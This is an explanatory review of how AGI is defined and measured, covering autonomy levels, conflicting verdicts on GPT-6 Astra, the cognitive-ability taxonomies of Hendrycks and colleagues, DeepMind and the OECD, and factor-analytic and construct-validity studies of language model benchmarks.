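This procedure can conflate an agent's design with its competence. Suppose a cautious billing agent prepares every invoice correctly but has to ask before sending it, while a careless one sends everything without asking and gets a third wrong. Both could fail the round that is run without a user. The careless agent would then not qualify for level 5, even though it works without anyone involved. Testers could tell the two apart by recording when each agent asks for help, whether or not it completes the task correctly.

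Feng and colleagues also propose certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so the agent's developer would have to renew it after adding a tool. TrustX's framework has adopted the five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. But a higher level does not always mean much more risk. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money after one click of approval about as risky as one that needs no click.

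### One model and several verdicts

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also thought so. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that neither had specified a definition or test. The society, which runs a research conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades.

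These tests measure different attributes. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test checks whether it can create something its designers cannot explain. For both, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. A test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage measures breadth by asking a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* Some capabilities had no comparable test results, but that does not show that Astra lacked them.

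The research firm Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using three criteria: learning, collaboration and building tools. Astra wrote its own software libraries while solving unfamiliar games, but it retained what it learned for only one session and collaborated unreliably.

Other verdicts depended on still other attributes:

| Judge or definition | Attribute | Verdict |
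|---|---|---|
| AGI Society | Results across many proposed tests | The evidence is insufficient |
| Forrester | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | Astra is AGI, but barely competent |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google | Generality alone | The first large language models were already AGI |
| Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher | Learning and reasoning with little data and computing power | Today's systems do not qualify |
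| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and performance at most economically valuable work | OpenAI has made no formal claim |

In Musser's report, Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree more about what AGI requires than about what current models can do. In Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's charter definition of AGI combines breadth of work and autonomy, and Astra's clearest advance is in autonomy. Astra can fill in forms, update records and install software largely on its own. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, so its ability to act alone did not guarantee that it finished the work.

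OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. The test measures exploration, modelling an environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not regard even a top score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and are much simpler than the real world.

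Forrester and DeepMind also define "competent AGI" differently. Forrester means a system that works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, whereas DeepMind means one that matches the average skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, regardless of supervision. Forrester's later stages are "independent", "strategic" and perhaps "superintelligent", so its scale first measures performance, then autonomy, then a kind of planning, and then performance again.

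A verdict also has to be about a single system. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. The AGI Society therefore declined to credit Astra with the discovery. A company could have one model that proves theorems, another that operates computers and a third that drives cars, but no system that can do all three.

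## Which cognitive abilities belong on the list?

A scheme that classifies only cognitive abilities avoids the mixture of abilities, roles and social bodies in OpenAI's ladder. Anyone designing one still has to decide which abilities to include, and where one ability ends and the next begins. One recent scheme took its list from a theory that psychologists built from test scores, another from a wider range of research on the mind, and a third from a panel of experts.

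### Abilities inferred from test scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this definition testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human abilities. Almost all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow this theory, explicitly or implicitly.

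Psychologists arrived at the theory through more than a century of factor analysis. They take many people's scores on many tests and look for a small number of unobserved factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Each test has a "loading" on a factor, which in the simplest case is its correlation with that factor. If two tests depend on the same factor and share nothing else, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings.

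Suppose people take two verbal tests and two spatial tests, and each test has a loading of 0.8 on its verbal or spatial factor. The two verbal tests should then correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), and so should the two spatial tests. If each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.32, two factors that correlate at 0.5 fit exactly (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32). A single factor would make all the correlations equal, and two unrelated factors would make the correlations between verbal and spatial tests zero, so neither fits. Since the verbal and spatial factors are correlated, a psychologist can repeat the analysis on them and infer a more general ability above both.

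The result is a hierarchy with three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Ten of the broad abilities are primary, including fluid reasoning, visual processing and short-term memory. The other six are sensory, motor or specific to one domain, such as smell, touch and specialist knowledge.

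Factor analysis is a better basis for this list than intuition, but it can find only abilities on which people differ. Nearly every adult can recognize a chair, so a test of chair recognition would correlate with almost nothing, even though a robot might fail it. The factors also depend on which tests psychologists include, so no factor for smell can appear if nobody tests it.

### The AGI score

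Hendrycks and colleagues turn the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 would count as AGI. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of motors and sensors. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of test questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

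| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
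| Long-term memory storage | Recall the subject of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

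GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. Both models also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). One question in that part is about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to give priority to breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that this treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would get 9 points for those two domains, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. The weights within domains raise similar doubts, since planning is worth one point, the same as judging simple patterns in music.

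With equal weights, a model's score also depends on how Hendrycks and colleagues group the abilities. McGrew's list has one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, but they count it as two domains, which gives it 20 points. If they had kept it as one of nine equal domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61% and GPT-4 28%. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would change the results even more, giving both models zero.

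*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with taking its domains from a theory that nobody designed for judging AI, but notes that CHC theory does not settle how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the domains or add them up. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shows how much room this leaves, since it uses the same theory to measure an AI system's generality but keeps only five domains.

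The totals are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's general capability index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, so the best current models would presumably score above 57%. Memory may still limit their scores, since Forrester found that GPT-6 Astra kept what it had learned for only one session.

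### Faculties from cognitive science

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, criticizes earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Its list draws on experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients as well as psychological theory. These methods can separate abilities that test scores might not. For example, people with amnesia can learn some skills through practice even though they have trouble learning facts, which is a reason to list the two kinds of learning separately.

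The taxonomy has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception, which takes in sensory information
- generation, which produces text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite" faculties that use several of the building blocks together. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show this.

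The definitions concern what a system accomplishes, not how, as in DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI*. Psychologists usually divide human memory into short-term and long-term systems, but Burnell and colleagues avoid that division because it describes brain mechanisms that AI may not share. They ask only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

Their evaluation protocol has three stages:

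1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers cannot train on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
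3. For each faculty, testers work out the percentage of people that the system outperforms. These ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

This reference group differs from the skilled adults used in *Levels of AGI*. Most people with a secondary education have no training in fields such as law or programming, so the 50th percentile will usually be a lower standard on specialist tasks.

Percentiles on separate faculties are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. If the faculties varied independently, the system would outperform only one person in 1,024 on all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real share would be larger, but still below half unless the same people were in the lower half every time.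 At the 99th percentile the problem almost disappears, because at most 10% of people could beat the system on even one faculty.

Tools also make it harder to tell which ability a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, with their built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They suggest that the people in the sample should at least have the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

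### The benchmark competition

DeepMind lacked good tests for half of the abilities in its taxonomy. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its two designers, describes a farming game in which the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical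 mistake, and then kept building.

In a second game, the player must discover which creatures are effective against which opponents. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13, when the rules reversed. The designer attributes this to a lack of both working memory and flexibility. The game therefore measures executive functions as a group better than it measures any one of them.

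*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a very different entry in the same category. Models had to assign employees to shifts, and their schedules were compared with the best possible ones, computed by software. The average score fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 85 to 54 on medium problems but lost by 31 to 48 on large ones, so even within this one test, which model has better "executive functions" depends on problem size.

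These entries are useful tests of planning and adaptation, but they fall far short of a cognitive profile. The protocol requires a large, representative sample, yet only five people tried Turn Bench, and all of them found it easy. Its designer also concedes there is no evidence that a good score carries over to practical work.

### Scales written by experts

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists wrote the OECD's nine five-level scales. The OECD says development took five years and ended with a review by 25 other researchers in late 2024. It published the scales as a beta version in June 2025. It had also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out.

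On every scale, level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes all aspects of the human ability. Where formal tests were missing, the experts used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the state of the art in November 2024. The evidence behind them varies a great deal:

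| Scale | Rating | Main evidence or example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of systems such as GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and logic programs |
| Creativity | 3 | Examples such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models' results on three benchmarks |
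| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | A sample of 120 applications, and judgements of 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks for robots |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD explains this as an indirect result of how it built the scales, since the experts put past achievements on the lower levels and unsolved problems on the higher ones. A 3 for vision and a 3 for creativity therefore do not mean that AI is equally close to people in both. The ratings also come from different systems. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, which has no language ability, while language models were typically at level 2.

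The rule for awarding a level is also inconsistent. The *Overview* requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, but the OECD's chapter on methods says that a rated AI can simulate all aspects up to that level. Language models had most of what level 3 in language requires, but they hallucinated and reasoned poorly, so under the stricter rule they would have been at level 2.

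The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination. The experts expected it to be solved at level 5 of the knowledge, learning and memory scale, but placed critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may have to harmonize the scales in a later version.

The OECD's *From PISA to AI* promised an update in early 2026. In June 2026, the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured a new measure that compares the nine scales with occupational requirements, but no revised ratings. Some of the 2024 judgements no longer hold. For example, the experts thought language models could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge, but OpenAI's unit distance result has since contradicted this.

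### The three lists compared

In the table below, a capital letter marks a separate entry, and "in" marks a topic that the scheme places inside a larger entry.

| Topic | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | General knowledge | in memory | in knowledge, learning and memory |
| Learning | in long-term memory storage | Learning | in knowledge, learning and memory |
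| Remembering | Long-term memory storage; Long-term memory retrieval | Memory | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Working memory | Working memory | in executive functions | – |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | in perception and generation | Language |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | in reasoning and problem solving | in problem solving |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning | in problem solving and language |
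| Solving problems | in on-the-spot reasoning | Problem solving | Problem solving |
| Planning | in on-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions | in problem solving |
| Attention | – | Attention | – |
| Metacognition | – | Metacognition | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Social ability | in on-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition | Social interaction |
| Creativity | in long-term memory retrieval | – | Creativity |
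| Vision | Visual processing | Perception | Vision |
| Hearing | Auditory processing | Perception | in language |
| Movement | – | Generation | Manipulation |
| Speed | Speed | – | – |
| Operating as a robot | – | – | Robotic intelligence |

Some of these differences only concern grouping. DeepMind treats world knowledge as one kind of memory, because a system that knows a fact has stored it. Hendrycks and colleagues separate knowledge from memory because the theory they use does, and their memory storage domain covers only new information. A language model that knows a great deal of history but forgets every conversation would get one middling score for memory from DeepMind, but a high score for knowledge and a zero for memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues. DeepMind's detailed taxonomy separates general facts from memories of particular events, so this difference is lost only if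 testers report scores for just the ten faculties.

The lists also classify reading and writing differently. CHC theory groups them in one broad ability, in which people's scores vary together. DeepMind puts reading under perception and writing under generation. The OECD has a single language scale, which also covers knowledge, reasoning and learning. A system with perfect grammar and weak reasoning would therefore do well at reading and writing under CHC theory but poorly on the OECD's language scale.

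Researchers disagree about whether creativity belongs on the list. Burnell and colleagues leave it out because a common definition requires creative work to be new and good, and judgements of quality are subjective and differ between fields. They add that novelty and quality might be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They prefer to measure abilities that contribute to creativity, such as cognitive flexibility and world knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues test only a small part of creativity, the ability to produce many ideas quickly.

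The OECD included creativity despite noting that researchers have defined it in a hundred or more ways. Its creativity scale shows why DeepMind was cautious. Levels 1 to 3 depend on the output, which must be valuable at level 1, also novel at level 2, and also surprising at level 3. The higher levels depend instead on the system's intentions, self-assessment and ability to adapt. The scale therefore switches to a different kind of criterion partway up, and its examples are not convincingly ordered. Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy is at level 3 and writing a personal wedding speech is at level 4, but a language model can draft a wedding speech without being able to play the game.

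Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters and want testers to measure it for every faculty, but they don't list it as a faculty itself because it also depends on a system's hardware and network connection. Their approach is better for AI, since a developer could raise a model's speed score by renting faster chips, without changing the model.

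### Composites beside their components

Under the checklist drawn from classification theory, no entry in a list should be a part or an attribute of another entry. None of the three lists fully meets this requirement.

The domains of Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to a single layer, since nearly all of them correspond to broad abilities in CHC theory. They are less uniform in type. General knowledge is a body of information, reading and mathematics are largely learned in school, and speed describes how a system performs any task. The domains also overlap. Reading comprehension counts under reading, and again under speed as reading speed. GPT-5 handled long texts much better than GPT-4, which raised its reading score but not its score for working memory with text.

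DeepMind deliberately lists composite abilities alongside their components. Problem solving, for example, relies heavily on reasoning and planning, which are also listed as building blocks. It is tested separately because a system could be good at each component and still fail to combine them. A billing model might interpret a contract correctly and calculate correctly, but fail to adjust the calculation to the contract's terms.

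Whether this does any harm depends on how people use the scores. Suppose that a list contains memory, reasoning and planning, and that problem solving depends on the last two:

| System | Memory | Reasoning | Planning | Average of three | Problem solving | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 62.5 |

The systems tie on the components, but B scores higher once the list includes the composite, because reasoning and planning then count more than once. An average should therefore leave composites out. A rule that requires a minimum score on every faculty can include them, because a system that fails at planning fails the rule whether or not it also fails at problem solving. DeepMind's profiles follow this second approach and have no total, so their composites are acceptable as long as nobody averages them with the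 other faculties.

The line between DeepMind's building blocks and its composite abilities is sometimes unclear. Burnell and colleagues place working memory under executive functions, a building block, but say that it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They also classify fluid reasoning as a form of problem solving, and therefore as composite, while CHC theory treats it as a primary broad ability. These two classifications are compatible because factor analysis shows that people's scores on fluid reasoning tests vary together, and either one mental process or a regular combination of several could cause that.

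The OECD's list has the most serious problem, because it mixes composite abilities with their components without marking which are which. It describes robotic intelligence as coordinating the full range of human abilities, including language, perception, movement, social interaction and problem solving, most of which have their own scales. Social interaction itself combines language, problem solving and physical embodiment. A weakness in reasoning can therefore lower a system's level on at least four of the nine scales, and counting the scales rated 2 or 3 would exaggerate that weakness's importance. The OECD lists these overlaps among the issues it still has to manage.

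"Robotic intelligence" also names a kind of machine, so a chatbot has no sensible place on its scale. The scale would fit better as a test of whole tasks in the physical world, reported separately from the abilities. The metacognition scale describes how much metacognition a task demands, while most of the other scales describe what a system can do. It could still be used to rate a system by the hardest tasks the system does reliably. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory can't be read this way because its third level refers to distributed representations, which are a way of storing information inside a system. A new design that performed equally well by other means would be hard to place.

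### Human lists for machines

All three schemes start from human abilities, but for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The OECD adds that human abilities change little over time, so scales based on them should stay informative while AI changes quickly.

The designer of Turn Bench finds it strange to say that language models have cognitive abilities, since it is debatable whether they have minds. On this view, human and machine intelligence correspond fairly well in behaviour but not in their internal workings. Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this objection by defining faculties by results, so "this model can plan" means only that it succeeds at tasks that need a plan. But the label then no longer explains the success, and whether performance on different planning tasks correlates in AI as it does in people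 is a separate question.

Burnell and colleagues go further than their critics in thinking it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will turn out to have cognitive processes that people lack. They already know of some unusual capabilities, such as perceiving surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and generating images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it. They receive it already divided into chunks of characters, which helps explain why they have had trouble with spelling.

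DeepMind added text perception to its taxonomy for this reason, although people have no equivalent. It proposes, as a minimum standard for AGI, that a system should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This shows how a list of human abilities can include a new one, but the comparison works only because the person and the model both end up understanding the same text, and no such comparison exists for lidar.

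Hendrycks and colleagues do not mark the difference when they award 3 of their 100 points for producing images and short videos, including a realistic clip of someone typing. Few well-educated adults could produce such a clip without a camera or software, so a typical member of the reference group might fall short of the score meant to represent human-level intelligence.

The OECD may extend its scales to what it calls qualitatively superhuman abilities, meaning things people cannot do at all, rather than things AI does faster or more accurately. For now, level 5 is the top of every scale, and any ability without a human counterpart has no scale. That is reasonable for a scheme that compares AI with people, but a regulator who wants to know everything a system can do would need to add abilities identified by studying AI systems.

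## Do human ability categories fit AI systems?

"Reasoning", "memory" and "attention" began as categories for describing people. Anyone can give a set of test questions one of these names, so it takes evidence to show that the categories also describe AI systems. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to judge a test's construct validity when there is no direct measurement to compare it with.

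### More than a label

If two tests measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together across test-takers. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and FrontierMath, where a language model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. The two tests should also correlate less strongly with tests of geography or history than with each other, which is called discriminant validity. If every test correlates equally with every other, some models are better at tests in general, and there is no reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

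An ability score should also have predictive validity, meaning it should help forecast results outside the test. For example, a model's scores on several arithmetic tests should help predict how often it will calculate billing charges correctly. If its average score across all subjects predicts this just as well, "arithmetic" adds nothing as a category.

Agreement between tests proves little if the tests share a fault. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical new benchmark for general intelligence, whose developers defend it by showing that models that do well on older benchmarks also do well on it. If the older benchmarks mostly reflect how much computing power went into training, the new one probably does too. Because tests can share faults in this way, Cronbach and Meehl wanted a whole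 network of predictions about a construct. The most useful predictions are those that would be very unlikely to come true if the theory were false.

### What factor analysis can show

Factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, tests convergent and discriminant validity together. Suppose a researcher gives two mathematics tests and two reading tests to 200 language models. The correlations below are invented.

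| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Maths 2 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Reading 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reading 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.80 |

These models seem to have one general ability. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variation, accounts for (1 + 0.82 + 0.64 + 0.64) ÷ 4 = 77.5% of the variance. The second accounts for 13.5%, and a common rule is to ignore components that account for less than a single test contributes, which here is 25%.

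However, every test also correlates with model size. The partial correlation between two tests, x and y, removes the effect of size, s:

r(xy, given s) = (r(xy) − r(xs) × r(ys)) ÷ √((1 − r(xs)²) × (1 − r(ys)²))

After controlling for model size, the correlation between a mathematics test and a reading test is (0.64 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0, and the correlation between the two mathematics tests is (0.82 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.5. Mathematics and reading are therefore unrelated abilities among models of the same size, and the apparent general ability was entirely due to differences in size.

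The example also shows why a factor describes a population and not how one test-taker works. A single model has only one score on each test, so correlations between tests can't be calculated from it alone. If the researcher had tested 200 models of equal size, the analysis would have found two factors instead of one, even though no individual model worked any differently.

Even a factor that appears in every sample may not be a single capacity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical fact that people's test scores correlate from the theory that one mental capacity causes this. Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. If the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, which is enough for a correlation of 0.5 even though none of the processes is general.

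### Factor studies of language models

In the first such study, from 2023, Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy, and three co-authors analysed how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. According to Kearns, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

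In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested whether human ability categories fit language models, using 591 models and 12 tests. They assigned the tests to four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific subjects. Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit with these four. The version that fit had one general factor and a smaller one that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. This is some of the most direct evidence against applying human categories to language models, though 12 tests are few for separating four abilities.

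Newer studies have mostly found a dominant factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creativity tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors (2023) | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of shared variance |
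| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 tests | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 19 reasoning and language tasks | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 model settings | 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of shared variance |
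| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% of all variance |

The factor is large by human standards. Krakauer notes that in people the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of all variance. That range is not strictly comparable with the factor's percentage of shared variance, which leaves out whatever is specific to a single test.

A model that does well on one test therefore usually does well on others. This does not prove each model has a general ability, since newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real reduction.

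Zhu also asked whether several factors predict results better than one overall score. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, but they did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu withheld one of these four and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. This small gain appeared only with linear prediction methods. It suggests that the average misses something, but does not show that what it misses matches any human ability.

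The number of factors can also depend on how researchers scale the scores. Kearns built a model that lets size influence each ability and converts scores to a logistic scale, on which a gain near the top or bottom counts for more. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The change of scale seems to be responsible, because a version with the logistic scale but no term for size produced almost the same three shares, though Kearns presents the result as an advantage of separating size from ability. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the main factor's share to 92%.

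Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since models began to specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% of the variance in 2023 and early 2024 (eight models) to 64% from late 2024 onwards (four models). With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a dominant factor.

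A factor named for a specific ability may also be the general factor. When *AGC-Bench* removed the effect of fluid reasoning from its creativity scores, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance. The paper concludes that creativity is more than fluid reasoning. But larger and newer models may also have more knowledge and write better, and controlling for fluid reasoning would not remove these advantages.

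These results partly justify single-number indices. The scale behind Epoch AI's index, published in 2025, combined 38 benchmarks and covered 179 models. Since most benchmarks rank models similarly, one number is a reasonable summary of progress over several years. It is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, because much of what it measures is the difference between old and new models.

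### How the sample affects the factors

Psychologists can sample a human population, but it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. If 20 of the 50 models in a study come from one original model that had extra training on code and law, they will tend to do well in both subjects. A factor analysis may then find a "code and law" factor that reflects only one developer's choice of training data.

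The results depend heavily on how researchers count related models. Zhu's main analysis treats each setting of a model, such as high or low reasoning effort, as a separate test-taker. When Zhu counted each model only once, the main factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

Selection can also hide a factor. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If a company requires a minimum total on two tests, any released model that is weak on one must be strong on the other. This lowers the correlation between the tests among released models, even if both measure the same ability.

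Training data can create correlations between test scores or hide them. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so two tests may correlate because the same websites cover both subjects. If the answers to three public benchmarks leak into some models' training data, those models will do better on all three, and the resulting factor will measure exposure to the answers. If the answers leak to every model, all the scores may approach 100%, leaving little variation to analyse.

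### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Comparing AI systems with people requires measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same level of ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In the simple linear form that Sühr and colleagues use,

score = α + λ × ability + error

where α is the expected score at zero ability and λ is how strongly the score depends on ability. Suppose that on a memory test α is 20 and λ is 10 for people, while α is 60 and λ is 2 for language models. Ignoring error, a model with an ability of 3 scores 66. A person would need an ability of 4.6 for the same score, so anyone who used the human scale would overestimate the model's memory.

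The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. These often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually reject the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires in which models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Scores on the opposite statements had correlations of +0.61 to +0.81 for models, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models' answers could look consistent on a standard reliability measure without following the five personality traits found in people.

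Ability tests may transfer better, because their questions have right answers and agreeing with everything earns few points. Researchers dispute how strict the requirement should be. According to *GYROval*, a widely used measure of human values fails the requirement when comparing people from different countries. A weaker version requires only that λ is the same in both groups, but α can still differ, so meeting it is not enough to compare a model's score with a human average.

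Invariance can fail between AI models too. MMLU, a popular knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If training on legal texts raises a model's law score by 10 percentage points but lowers its chemistry score by 20, the model will answer about 116 more of these questions correctly. Its average score will rise, but few people would say it has become more intelligent.

### The case against using human tests directly

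Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter written for the OECD, gives six reasons not to use human tests directly on AI:

1. Psychologists design tests for a particular population, and the tests may not measure the same thing outside it.
2. People have bodies and act in the world, while many AI systems are only components of a larger system.
3. One person can take many tests, but reports of AI success often combine results from different systems.
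4. Developers can build a system for a particular test.
5. Human and AI abilities only partly overlap, and AI has some that people lack.
6. AI systems use different resources, such as far more data, and may depend on hidden human work.

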